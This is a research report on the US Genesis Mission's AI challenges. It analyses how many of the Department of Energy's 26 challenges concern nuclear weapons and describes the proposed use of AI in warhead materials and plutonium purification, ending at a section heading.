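# Nuclear weapons problems among the first challenges of the US Genesis Mission

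## The Genesis Mission and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up research and engineering with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. DOE runs 17 national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to battery materials, and is also responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. On 12 February 2026 the department published 26 science and technology challenges for the programme. Most concern civilian subjects such as fusion energy, the power grid and quantum computing. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that seven focus on nuclear weapons and national security.

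The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, maintains and produces US nuclear warheads and works against nuclear proliferation and terrorism. Two circumstances shape what NNSA wants from AI. First, the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so the agency has to assess its warheads in other ways. Second, the country let many of its warhead factories deteriorate after the Cold War, and they cannot produce as much as the military now wants.

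### The executive order

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It requires the Secretary of Energy to set up and run the mission's central computing system, the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is to combine supercomputers and secure cloud computing with federal scientific data, simulation and design tools, and foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data) for particular sciences. It is also to include AI agents, which use software tools or equipment to carry out tasks in several steps, and machinery for automated experiments and manufacturing.

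These parts are meant to work as a cycle in which researchers train models on decades of government data, agents use the models to propose and run experiments, and the results go back into the models. In the *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), the under secretary for science who leads the mission told a House committee that DOE would build such cycles linking computers to its lasers, 3D printers and robotic chemistry laboratories. The stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of US research and development within a decade.

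The Secretary had 60 days, until 23 January 2026, to send the president's science adviser at least 20 challenges of national importance that AI might help to solve. The adviser then had 30 days to review them and work with other agencies on a longer list. DOE had 90 days to identify the available computing resources, 120 days to pick a first set of data and models, and 240 days to review the government's robotic laboratories and production facilities. It had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. The Secretary must update the list of challenges every year.

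The order required the challenges to cover at least six fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion energy, quantum information science, and microelectronics. It never uses the word "weapon", but its terms are broad enough to include weapons work. It lists strengthening national security among the mission's aims, and "production plants, and national security sites" among the resources that the mission brings together. Within DOE, most of those plants and sites are NNSA's.

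The order requires the platform to meet federal requirements on classification, supply-chain security and cybersecurity. Companies and universities that want access to its data, models or computers must pass vetting and comply with classification and export controls. The order leaves DOE to work out how classified weapons data and open science could share what it calls a "secure, unified platform." It also leaves most of the financing to DOE, as it commits no funding, which Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, a report for the American Institute of Physics.

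### One department for particle physics and warheads

DOE looks after both particle accelerators and hydrogen bombs for historical reasons. The weapons complex began in 1942 with the Manhattan Engineer District, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*. Building a bomb took basic research in nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy as well as factories. After the war, Congress gave the laboratories and factories to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which kept funding both kinds of work. DOE inherited them in 1977. Congress set up NNSA in 2000 to run the weapons side with some independence from the rest of the department.

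Supervision of the laboratories still reflects this division. DOE's Office of Science oversees ten of the 17, NNSA oversees three, and four other offices oversee one each, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The three NNSA laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are the weapons laboratories, which design warheads and assess their condition.

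Responsibility for nuclear weapons is also divided between DOE and the military. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, develops and operates the missiles and aircraft and sets the military requirements for the warheads they carry. DOE and NNSA develop, produce and maintain the warheads, according to the 2020 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex*.

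Contractors do most of NNSA's work. They employ about 60,000 people, according to NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, and about 2,000 federal staff oversee them. Weapons programmes make up more than four-fifths of NNSA's budget request for 2027. The agency also runs programmes against proliferation and nuclear terrorism and supplies reactors for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, described the work of the main sites to Congress in April 2026 in the *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*.

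| Site | State | Main role in the weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | New Mexico | Designs the nuclear parts of warheads and makes plutonium pits |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | California | Designs the nuclear parts of warheads and runs the largest NNSA laser and supercomputer |
| Sandia National Laboratories | New Mexico and California | Designs non-nuclear parts and makes power sources and radiation-hardened electronics |
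| Kansas City National Security Campus | Missouri | Makes non-nuclear parts |
| Y-12 National Security Complex | Tennessee | Processes uranium and lithium |
| Savannah River Site | South Carolina | Supplies tritium gas and is preparing to make pits |
| Pantex Plant | Texas | Assembles and dismantles warheads and works on high explosives |
| Nevada National Security Site | Nevada | Hosts experiments at the former underground test site |

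A pit is the plutonium core of a warhead's first stage. High explosive squeezes the pit until a fission chain reaction starts, tritium gas strengthens that reaction, and the energy released sets off a more powerful second stage. Most of a warhead's parts are non-nuclear, such as batteries, switches, electronics and casings.

### Stewardship in place of explosive tests

Until 1992 the United States could check a warhead design with a test explosion. It carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, most underground in Nevada, the last in September 1992. Congress and President George H. W. Bush then agreed to a moratorium, which President Bill Clinton extended. Warheads age as their plutonium decays and their explosives and plastics change chemically, and half of their tritium decays in about 12 years. In earlier decades a new type had usually replaced an old one before ageing became a serious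 concern. After the moratorium, the laboratories had to keep existing types working for much longer and could not explode one to check that it still worked.

The Department of Energy's page *Nuclear Security* defines stockpile stewardship as the programme that uses computer models, non-nuclear experiments and diagnostic tools to keep the US nuclear stockpile safe, secure and reliable without underground tests.

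Maintaining the weapons starts with surveillance. Every year NNSA withdraws a sample of warheads from the stockpile, takes them apart, and has its laboratories and plants inspect and test the pieces. If inspectors find corrosion on a metal surface, or an explosive that has become slightly denser, they need to know whether the change matters.

Experiments provide part of the answer. In Nevada, scientists shock small amounts of plutonium with high explosive without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, so these experiments are called subcritical. At Livermore's National Ignition Facility, lasers heat and compress tiny targets to temperatures and pressures otherwise found in exploding weapons. In April 2025, a target there produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy after receiving 2.08 megajoules from the laser, a record that Williams cited to Congress. Sandia's Z machine uses very large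 electrical pulses for related experiments.

No permitted experiment reproduces the whole explosion, so the laboratories simulate it. Their codes calculate how the explosive burns, how the metal moves, how the chain reaction grows and how energy reaches the second stage. The programmers check these codes against the new experiments and measurements from the old explosive tests. A physicist can then use a code that passes these checks to estimate how much the corroded part would change the weapon's performance.

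All of this informs the annual assessment, in which the directors of the three weapons laboratories judge whether each type of warhead remains safe and reliable and whether any problem would require an explosive test to resolve. The head of US Strategic Command, which would use the weapons, makes a separate judgment, and the results go to the president and Congress. If a defect is serious, NNSA can replace the part, and the military can change how it handles or relies on the weapon.

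The method relies on inference instead of direct demonstration. Its simulations are most reliable when the warhead closely resembles one that the laboratories tested before 1992. Each aged component, substitute material or new manufacturing process makes the warhead slightly less like those tested. AI does not remove this problem, because a model trained on simulations reproduces their errors, and one trained on test data is limited to what existed in 1992 and what non-nuclear experiments have added since.

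### Upkeep, modernization and new weapons

Official documents often use "deterrence" or "modernization" for several activities that differ a good deal in what they do to the arsenal.

NNSA keeps existing warheads in working order by replacing parts with limited lives, above all the tritium supply, and repairing faults found during surveillance. Modernization goes further and involves rebuilding or altering a type that is already in service. For example, NNSA finished the last unit of the W88 Alt 370, an upgrade to a submarine missile warhead, in December 2025. It is also refurbishing a cruise missile warhead in the W80-4 programme and expects the first complete unit in 2027. The B61-13, a variant of an existing bomb, went into production in May 2025 and gives the president more options against what Williams called "certain harder and large-area military targets".

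NNSA is also developing new weapons. The W93, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, is due to enter production in the mid-2030s. In 2025, NNSA set up a team that is supposed to demonstrate novel systems within two years and have them ready for the military to field within another two. Concepts under study include better ways to destroy hard and deeply buried targets.

The boundaries between these purposes are not sharp. NNSA lists the W93 under "Stockpile Modernization", next to the refurbishment of old types. A plant that can make pits or electronics faster can also do so for an old warhead or a new one. An AI tool that spots aged parts is fairly easy to classify as upkeep, but one that speeds up production could serve all three purposes.

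In his April 2026 testimony, Williams said that NNSA would no longer be only a stewardship body but "an organization focused on weapons production". He blamed decades of underinvestment for lost capabilities and said that some uranium work at Y-12 still takes place in a building from the Manhattan Project era. Construction is part of the remedy, and software could be another part if the Genesis challenges succeed.

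### AI and computing before Genesis

NNSA's involvement with AI predates the executive order. It was already one of the world's largest users of supercomputers because of its simulation work. Its El Capitan machine at Livermore can perform up to 1.8 quintillion (1.8 × 10¹⁸) calculations per second and, according to Williams, was recertified in 2025 as the fastest in the world. By July 2026, IFP was reporting that China had taken the lead in conventional supercomputing. Before the end of 2025, NNSA had also announced two more machines, Mission and Vision, which Gil described as combining high-performance computing with advanced AI capacity for national security work.

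Machine learning was already part of stewardship too. The Department of Energy's page *AI* reports that surrogate models are "dramatically speeding up" stockpile simulations. A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow physics simulation. Researchers run the full simulation many times with different inputs, train a neural network to predict its outputs, and use the network to search far more cases than the simulation could handle. They can then run the full simulation on the cases that look important.

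Gil told Congress in December 2025 that NNSA's partnership with OpenAI had put one of the world's most powerful AI models into DOE's classified computing environments. Congress had passed a law in July 2025, several months before the Genesis Mission was announced, that included $115 million for NNSA to speed up its missions with AI.

On 1 December 2025, a week after Trump signed the order, NNSA published a request for information titled *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025). Agencies use such requests to collect ideas and rough prices from companies, universities and others, without offering a contract. In its press release, NNSA (2025) was more direct about purpose than the White House had been, describing its part in the mission as "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines" and strengthening efforts against nuclear proliferation.

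The questions show what NNSA thought it lacked. It asked which advanced models a supplier could train, adapt and run inside classified networks, particularly for complex physics and engineering, and how those models would connect to its existing classified supercomputers. It also asked how to prepare scientific data for training, remove sensitive details, and build a classified archive that researchers could search and reuse. Other questions covered how to combine general-purpose AI with models trained on NNSA's own data, which problems in deterrence and nonproliferation should come first, how to govern shared data, and the total cost, including hardware, software and licences.

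Answers were due on 23 January 2026, which was also the Secretary of Energy's deadline for submitting the list of challenges to the White House. The answers therefore probably had little influence on the first version of the list.

### How DOE made the February list

Much of the list seems to be older than the Genesis Mission. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation* (2026), a set of slides for a July 2026 training course at Argonne National Laboratory, traces the list to late 2024, when parts of DOE, including NNSA and the Office of Science, had put forward 134 proposals for "AI Lighthouse" challenges. A first review cut these to 33 topics, nine of them from NNSA. Merging overlapping topics in biotechnology, critical minerals, materials and microelectronics then reduced the number to 26. This account is informal, is based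 on a recovered archive of files, and may leave out steps, but it fits IFP's judgment that the challenges come largely from research projects already under way at the national laboratories.

A DOE committee was working on the list in December 2025. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil discussed the choice of problems on a visit to Brookhaven National Laboratory in early February. Gil said that not every problem suits AI at present, because some lack data and others need methods that do not exist yet. A suitable problem has "good data scaling laws", meaning that the model keeps improving as its developers enlarge it and train it on more data. Warheads fit this standard awkwardly, because simulations and laboratory experiments can produce more data but full explosive tests cannot.

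DOE's public descriptions of the mission's national security side also changed over these months. In December, Gil described it in terms of critical materials, supply chains, defence-ready materials and advanced manufacturing, and did not mention warheads. By April 2026, the Department of Energy fact sheet *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* (2026) described it as "ensuring the safety and reliability of the U.S. nuclear stockpile" while speeding up the development of defence-ready materials.

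The list came out between those two dates, on 12 February. The Department of Energy's press release, *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), says officials picked each challenge for its potential to bring measurable benefits to Americans and to make progress through the mission's AI platforms, facilities and partnerships. Only one of the release's nine examples came from NNSA's part of the list, a plan to digitize eight decades of "nuclear research" for use in energy and security decisions. The list mentions that these records include nuclear weapon tests, but the release does not. Williams was more explicit in a quotation further down, naming "modernizing our nuclear deterrent" as one use of AI.

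The Department of Energy's list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, gives each challenge one page with four parts. "Challenge" describes the problem. "AI Solution" describes the kind of AI system DOE would build or use. "Justification" gives the reasons DOE is the right body to do it, usually its data, laboratories and computers. "National Impact" lists the expected benefits.

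The page on the power grid is typical. The problem is that electricity demand is growing faster than the grid can comfortably handle. The proposed solution is to apply deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to newly combined data so that planners and operators can decide faster. DOE cites its test sites and partnerships with grid operators to justify its role, and it promises cheaper and more reliable power.

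The figures on these pages are loose targets. On the grid page, the Department of Energy aims for an improvement of "at least 10%" in electricity cost and reliability, but in its press release of the same day it puts the improvement at "up to 10 percent". This inconsistency would be hard to explain if the number came from an engineering estimate.

Most of the NNSA pages also include a sentence on what the proposed system needs before it can work, such as shared data standards, tested models, audit logs, or ways to move information between classified networks. Each of these is a large piece of work in itself. None of the 26 pages gives a budget, names a project leader, or reports a result. IFP has urged DOE to choose fewer challenges and to set outcomes for them that Congress could check.

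An entry on the list is therefore a statement of intent, and funding depends on separate decisions. DOE's first big call for research teams, in March 2026, covered 21 areas that only partly match the 26 challenges. Even the teams that DOE picked in July 2026 had no guarantee of support. DOE warned in the announcement that selection only opened negotiations, which it could cancel for any reason before issuing funds.

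## Which of the 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons

Eight of the 26 challenges on the February list belong to NNSA. Five concern making or maintaining US warheads, and three concern defence against nuclear weapons or material held by others. The other 18 are civilian, although three deal with nuclear subjects: power reactors, fusion and radioactive waste cleanup.

Other people have counted differently, partly because none of the 26 titles contains the word "weapon". A reader who goes by titles alone will mistake several of the weapons challenges for energy research.

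### Scientific American's seven

Seven of the 26 challenges focus on nuclear weapons and national security, according to *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, a June 2026 Scientific American article by the science journalist Sarah Scoles that ran in print as "Let There Be Weapons". Scoles wrote that most public descriptions of the mission emphasize science, while the list has "a more martial side". DOE headquarters, Los Alamos and Livermore did not respond to her requests for comment, so the count is hers and unofficial.

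Scoles described seven tasks for AI. Three are about protecting people from nuclear threats:

- combining sensor readings, simulations and intelligence to detect and respond to a nuclear or radiological attack
- speeding up nuclear forensics, the analysis of nuclear material or explosion debris to find out where it came from
- searching satellite images and other data for signs that nuclear material is going where it should not

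The other four are about the US arsenal:

- searching DOE's archive of old experiments and weapons tests
- scheduling and steering new experiments
- helping with safety planning at hazardous facilities
- tightening the handoff between the people who design weapons and the people who produce them

She did not give the official titles, so matching her tasks to the list requires comparing the two texts. By that comparison, each task fits one entry, and the matching entries are the last seven on the list, on pages 20 to 26.

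The NNSA entry that Scoles did not describe, "Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence", is on page 12, between an entry on data centres and one on automated laboratories. In it, the Department of Energy proposes AI agents that would invent and test new ways to purify plutonium, the metal in a warhead's core. This is at least as close to weapons work as digitizing old records, which Scoles did include, so her count looks one too low. She may have missed the entry because of its position.

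### No entry gives AI control of a launch

Scoles also asked how alarming this work is. Herbert Lin of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation told her that nobody is proposing to let AI decide on a nuclear attack, and that no one in the military, the National Security Council or weapons acquisition wants that. He described a range of uses, from an AI grammar checker for a nuclear policy memo to AI control of launches. Scoles placed the Genesis plans in between, with the handoff from design to production nearer the frightening end.

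The list supports Lin on this point. None of the 26 entries concerns command and control, the systems through which a president would order a nuclear strike. The military, not DOE, runs those systems.

The entry on responding to nuclear threats is about emergency teams that deal with a suspected device or a release of radiation. The Department of Energy (DOE) wants people to approve the steps and auditors to be able to check them. DOE also promises to strengthen deterrence by "embedding AI into critical decision loops". Of all the wording in the 26 challenges, this phrase comes closest to describing launch control, and it could be mistaken for that out of context.

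### How others sorted the list

Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, counted three challenges on "nuclear weapons development and deterrence" and seven on civil nuclear matters. The three weapons challenges are responding to nuclear threats, tracing nuclear material to its source, and linking weapon design with production, which is the only one that involves making weapons.

The magazine classed seven challenges as civil. Three of them, on reactors, fusion and cleanup, are clearly civilian. The other four belong to NNSA and cover old records, experiments, safety reviews and the monitoring of nuclear material abroad. The classification is odd because the magazine's civil section reproduced DOE's own text about classified weapon tests and "challenges to our nuclear deterrence". The magazine put the materials challenge in neither group.

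A day after DOE published the list, the American Nuclear Society's magazine, Nuclear News, sorted it in a similar way. Its article *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) named five challenges related to nuclear energy, three of which were NNSA's entries on records, experiments and safety reviews. The article described the archive in the records challenge as information about nuclear science and didn't mention the weapon tests.

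The Institute for Progress placed six challenges under national security in an appendix to its report. Five are NNSA's, including the materials challenge that Scoles and Nuclear Engineering International had left out. The sixth is the supply of critical minerals, which has no stated link to nuclear weapons. The institute put NNSA's experiments under basic science, the agency's safety reviews under cost reduction, and the agency's old records in a category of their own. It warned that its categories overlap substantially.

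Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that follows the Livermore laboratory, started its analysis with the weapons complex rather than the challenge titles. It named four kinds of Genesis work as directly connected to the complex: new materials, more experiments, searchable weapons records, and AI help with safety paperwork and production planning. Both trade magazines had treated three of these as civil.

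Much of this disagreement arises because the titles are ambiguous. "Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities" could describe a programme for test reactors, and "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research" could describe a library project. Only three titles contain the word "deterrence", the usual official term for the purpose of nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's April fact sheet divides the challenges into energy, discovery science and national security, but does not assign each challenge to a group.

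### Three tests

A challenge could be said to concern nuclear weapons for any of three separate reasons: NNSA is responsible for the work, the work helps make or maintain warheads, or it helps defend against nuclear weapons or material held by others.

Eight of the 26 entries (31%) pass the test of NNSA ownership. In seven of them, the Department of Energy cites NNSA's facilities, data or expertise as the reason for doing the work there. The eighth, on safety reviews, does not name NNSA in its justification, but its statement of the problem refers to "NNSA's modernization and production mission," which is enough to show that the work is NNSA's. A search of only the justifications would also find seven entries, but they would differ from Scoles's seven by including materials and excluding safety reviews.

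Some of the eight entries owned by NNSA fall under nonproliferation or emergency response rather than warhead work. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) lists these as separate duties of the agency.

A challenge that involves a weapons laboratory does not necessarily concern nuclear weapons. The entry on oil, gas and geothermal energy cites software from Los Alamos and Livermore. Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* that the two New Mexico laboratories in the title would lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

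Five of the 26 challenges (19%) concern making or maintaining warheads. Three of the five involve physical production. The materials challenge is meant to speed up the delivery of "strategic components", the design and production challenge to provide "new weapons systems", and the safety challenge to get manufactured components out of the plants sooner.

The challenges on old records and new experiments are included because stockpile stewardship depends on past test results and new laboratory experiments for its evidence. The Department of Energy also links both to stewardship, promising "informed decision-making in nuclear stewardship" from the records and faster stewardship decisions from the experiments. Neither challenge produces any part of a weapon, so a strict reader could leave them out, which would reduce the count to three (12%).

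The entries cannot be divided into those about maintaining old warheads and those about producing new ones. DOE's entry on design and production, for instance, covers both new weapons and timely modernization programmes.

Three of the 26 challenges, or 12%, concern defence against others' nuclear weapons and material. They cover emergency response, detecting secret weapons programmes or smuggled material, and nuclear forensics.

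Forensics is the least clear case. The Department of Energy argues that tracing material quickly will deter attackers because they will expect "decisive American retribution", a threat that rests partly on the US arsenal. But the work would not change any US warhead, and its immediate purpose is to identify someone else's material.

No challenge meets both the warhead criterion and the defence criterion when judged by its main purpose, so the groups of five and three add up to NNSA's eight. The two groups have some secondary overlaps. DOE lists treaty verification among the benefits of digitizing old records, and the forensics challenge draws on archives of nuclear tests.

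| Challenge | Class | Among Scientific American's seven? | Class in Nuclear Engineering International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence | Warheads | No | None |
| Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research | Warheads | Yes | Civil nuclear |
| Increasing Experimental Capacity at Nuclear Research Facilities | Warheads | Yes | Civil nuclear |
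| Integrating Design and Production Operations for Nuclear Deterrence | Warheads | Yes | Defence |
| Streamlining Production, Removing Red Tape, and Ensuring Safety in the Nuclear Enterprise | Warheads | Yes | Civil nuclear |
| Accelerating Nuclear Threat Assessment, Preparedness, and Response | Others' weapons and material | Yes | Defence |
| Safeguarding Nuclear Materials from Proliferation Threats | Others' weapons and material | Yes | Civil nuclear |
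| Strengthening Deterrence Through Attribution of Nuclear and Radiological Signatures | Others' weapons and material | Yes | Defence |
| Delivering Nuclear Energy That is Faster, Safer, Cheaper | Civil nuclear | No | Civil nuclear |
| Accelerating Delivery of Fusion Energy | Civil nuclear | No | Civil nuclear |
| Transforming Nuclear Cleanup and Restoration | Civil nuclear | No | Civil nuclear |
| Reenvisioning Advanced Manufacturing and Industrial Productivity | Other civilian | No | None |
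| Reimagining Construction and Operation of Buildings | Other civilian | No | None |
| Scaling the Biotechnology Revolution | Other civilian | No | None |
| Securing America's Critical Minerals Supply | Other civilian | No | None |
| Discovering Quantum Algorithms with AI | Other civilian | No | None |
| Realizing Quantum Systems for Discovery | Other civilian | No | None |
| Recentering Microelectronics in America | Other civilian | No | None |
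| Securing U.S. Leadership in Data Centers | Other civilian | No | None |
| Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories | Other civilian | No | None |
| Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality | Other civilian | No | None |
| Enhancing Particle Accelerators for Discovery | Other civilian | No | None |
| Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos | Other civilian | No | None |
| Predicting U.S. Water for Energy | Other civilian | No | None |
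| Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy | Other civilian | No | None |
| Unleashing Subsurface Strategic Energy Assets | Other civilian | No | None |

### Borderline cases

Of the 26 challenges, 11 (42%) concern nuclear subjects, military or civil. The three civil ones are fairly easy to separate from the rest. In the reactor entry, the Department of Energy (DOE) wants AI to help design, license, build and run nuclear power plants, with schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs more than 50% lower. The fusion entry is about putting fusion power on the grid. Weapons scientists also study fusion, using the large laser at Livermore, but DOE built this entry around its plan for commercial energy.

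The cleanup challenge is harder to classify because the waste is largely a product of the arms race. The Department of Energy estimates that its remaining cleanup will cost $540 billion over eight decades, and it counts about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste in tanks. The entry names treatment plants, including one called the Defense Waste Processing Facility, at Savannah River in South Carolina and Hanford in Washington state, two sites that made plutonium for bombs.

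The work nevertheless fails all three tests. DOE's Office of Environmental Management, not NNSA, is responsible for it, and treating the waste neither makes a warhead nor protects anyone from a foreign one. The benefits that DOE claims, such as reusing nuclear materials for energy and medicine, are also civilian. Because the waste comes from past weapons production, treating it would belong in an account of everything that nuclear weapons have led the government to do, but not in an account of what AI might do for the arsenal.

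Monitoring nuclear material is defence work, because its purpose is to catch anyone who is trying to build a weapon. Nuclear Engineering International had some reason to call it civil, since the Department of Energy presents it as a response to growing worldwide demand for nuclear power, which gives inspectors more material and more facilities to watch.

The phrase "national security" doesn't reliably separate NNSA's eight challenges from the 18 civilian ones. The Department of Energy also uses it in five of the civilian entries: reactors, critical minerals, microelectronics, automated laboratories and the design of new materials. Including those five would bring the count to 13, half the list, but none of the 18 mentions weapons, warheads or deterrence. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore employee now at the Institute for Law and AI, told Scoles that much of the science is dual use, meaning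 that it has both civilian and military applications. That may well be true, but it concerns how the results could be used rather than what DOE has asked for.

### The advice to choose fewer

The Institute for Progress's summary of the list included "deploying more and better nuclear weapons" among the national security aims. The word "more" goes beyond the list, in which DOE promises new weapons sooner and at lower cost but does not set a number of warheads or call for a larger arsenal. Faster production would make a larger arsenal easier to build, but the president and Congress would decide whether to build one.

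The think tank's main complaint was about management. It noted that the executive order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which "had one goal, not 26", and advised DOE to concentrate on a few outcomes. It also wanted the department to decide whether to put the challenges or the shared computing platform first, because building a general tool for scientists is a different job from solving particular problems. Doing both at once would strain the department, especially without extra money.

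For the remaining challenges, the Institute for Progress wanted results that Congress could measure, such as a stated reduction in electricity prices or cleanup costs. Members of Congress could receive national security goals in classified briefings. A few of the weapons entries already include similar targets. In the entry on safety reviews, DOE aims to cut planning and documentation time by over 50%, but it does not give the current time, which is needed to check the result.

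Shortening the list might not reduce the share of weapons work. The Institute for Progress recommended that DOE favour work to which the government can contribute something companies cannot, such as basic science, classified research and national coordination problems like the power grid. Most of NNSA's work is classified research, so there would be a strong case for keeping its challenges, while those in fields where private firms already lead might be cut. Any cut would also meet resistance, because different laboratories work on different challenges and members of Congress defend the laboratories in their own states and districts.

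### Whether the list "targets nuclear weapons"

Five of the 26 challenges involve making or maintaining US warheads, and nearly a third belong to the agency responsible for those warheads. Eighteen have no stated connection with nuclear weapons except the waste left by past production, so it is wrong to say that the list as a whole targets nuclear weapons.

Most of the 26 challenges concern science, energy and industry, but some concern nuclear weapons. Scoles's headline, that Genesis puts AI to work on nuclear weapons, is therefore accurate about part of the programme. The line beneath it goes too far in contrasting DOE's talk of scientific discovery with the first challenges, which "tell a different story". The Institute for Progress made the opposite error when it introduced the list as "26 energy-related challenges", even though its own summary describes the weapons work.

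NNSA's share of the challenges is also a weak measure of effort, because one challenge may end up with far more money and staff than another. Eight of 26 is not surprisingly many for NNSA, which is a very large part of DOE. Williams asked Congress for $32.8 billion for the agency for 2027, about four times the roughly $8 billion that the Institute for Progress gives as the annual budget of DOE's Office of Science.

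The list also omits some of what NNSA wants from the mission. Williams told Congress in April that the agency would use its supercomputers to take advantage of Genesis and would invest in projects to speed up the "discovery, optimization, and manufacture of new materials and weapons designs". He requested $910 million for the simulation and computing programme behind that work. Tri-Valley CAREs argues that even civilian Genesis projects at Livermore may strengthen the staff, facilities and computing that the weapons programme uses.

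The shares can mislead, as the revised list of July 2026 shows. The number of challenges in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* rose from 26 to 33 as other agencies added subjects such as childhood cancer, veterans' health and space missions. NNSA's eight challenges became five, partly because DOE combined experiments, design and production into one. NNSA also shares a new sixth challenge with the Department of War, on the design of conventional and nuclear weapons. Including that challenge, NNSA's share of the list fell from 31% to 18%, while DOE used the word "weapon" in a title for the first time.

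## Materials for warheads, including plutonium

"Accelerating Materials Discovery, Production, and Qualification for Strategic Deterrence", the challenge that Scientific American's count left out, covers both nuclear materials, such as plutonium, and non-nuclear ones. The non-nuclear materials in a warhead include explosives, plastics and alloys. The Department of Energy wants to use AI to shorten the time between the first idea for a material and its use in a weapon. Qualification, the process of showing that a material, part or manufacturing process meets its requirements, is probably the hardest step to shorten.

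### From simulation to approval

A small problem in NNSA's explosives programme helps explain the proposal. The agency needs a new supplier for a replacement binder, the plastic that holds explosive powder together, and the binder must work without changes to the rest of the explosive. NNSA lists this among its 2027 tasks but does not mention AI.

Under DOE's plan, work on a problem like this would start with physics simulations on supercomputers, which would predict how each candidate material behaves. The AI system would drop the weak candidates and adjust the promising ones, and robotic laboratories would then run experiments on the best. The results would go back into the computer models to make the next round of predictions more accurate.

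Once a plant began making the material, sensors in the production equipment would monitor the process for anomalies, and software would correct it as it ran. Software would also assemble a "risk-based qualification package", a file of evidence focused on the most serious possible failures. Several sites could review the file at once.

Like the warhead work, DOE's civilian materials challenge relies on simulations and automated experiments. The two differ mainly in how much evidence is required before a material may be used.

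### Why qualification takes years

A new material can fail in many ways, and some failures take years to appear. Engineers check that the material has the right properties, that the plant can make it consistently, that it survives heat, vibration and radiation, and that it will not react with neighbouring parts during decades in storage. Heating samples can speed up ageing, but engineers then have to show that the heated samples change in the same way as samples that age naturally. The US has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so engineers cannot use one to find problems that smaller tests miss.

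At the Y-12 plant, for example, reviewers agreed in July 2017 that a new uranium casting technology had reached the stage at which a full-scale prototype works in realistic conditions, according to NNSA. Engineers then studied the metal's chemistry, the tooling and the furnace settings. In 2025 NNSA set up a team of weapon designers and production staff to manage the move into production. Its plans for fiscal year 2026, about nine years after the review, still included environmental, ageing and compatibility tests on cast parts.

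Qualification accounts for only part of that time. The building that will house the furnaces is also late, with completion now due in January 2032, so NNSA had less reason to hurry. AI might have saved some months, for instance by choosing which castings to make next or by predicting stresses in the metal, but it could not have made the parts age faster.

DOE expects sensors and automatic corrections to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing". The savings could be large, because many tests destroy the part, and tests on plutonium also use scarce laboratory space, expose workers to radiation and create waste. If inspectors could confirm from sensor records that a hundred parts went through the process the same way, they might need to cut up only a few.

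Less testing would also carry risks. A sensor records only what its designers chose to measure. Software that looks for anomalies compares each part with earlier ones, so a flaw that every earlier part shares will look normal. Production-line sensors also cannot detect a reaction that starts ten years later inside a sealed warhead.

A further risk is that if the same model recommends a material, controls its production and selects the evidence for approval, a mistake in the model could affect all three steps. Tests by people who do not use that model could catch such a mistake. DOE promises to keep "safety or oversight" intact, but it does not specify which tests it would drop or keep. A missed flaw could end up in every warhead of a type before surveillance, the yearly inspection of sample warheads, revealed it.

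### The promise of plutonium purification in days

In the February version of the challenge, the Department of Energy proposes "automated AI agents" that would "invent and test new plutonium purification methods" and pass only the best options to scientists for review. The department says this would cut development from months to "just days".

DOE cites no trial, prototype or past project to support this figure, and it does not define "test". If the agents tested their ideas only in simulation, a few days would be plausible. Tests on real plutonium would need robotic equipment inside a heavily guarded nuclear building, and safety approval for whatever the agents might try. DOE does not describe such a laboratory.

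The promise also covers only developing a method, which may be the quick part. Y-12 recently installed a new process for purifying uranium. The project ran 38% over its original budget and 35 months late, according to *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Saving a few months on development would make little difference to a project like that.

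In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) changed its list so that "this workflow," instead of AI agents, would invent and test purification methods. DOE still promises to do this in days instead of months, with scientists reviewing the work. It gives no reason for the change, and it proposes agents for weapon design and production elsewhere on the same list. A workflow that invents and tests methods would probably need something like agents, so the technical plan may be the same.

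Other edits, which may matter more, shift the challenge from finding new materials towards producing parts. The July version no longer includes software that automatically assembles qualification packages for several sites to approve. Robotic laboratories and sensors that were meant to "run experiments" in the February version are now meant to "accelerate certification processes". DOE also replaced "new materials development" with "new technology development" and added a reference to faster production.

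### The race to make pits

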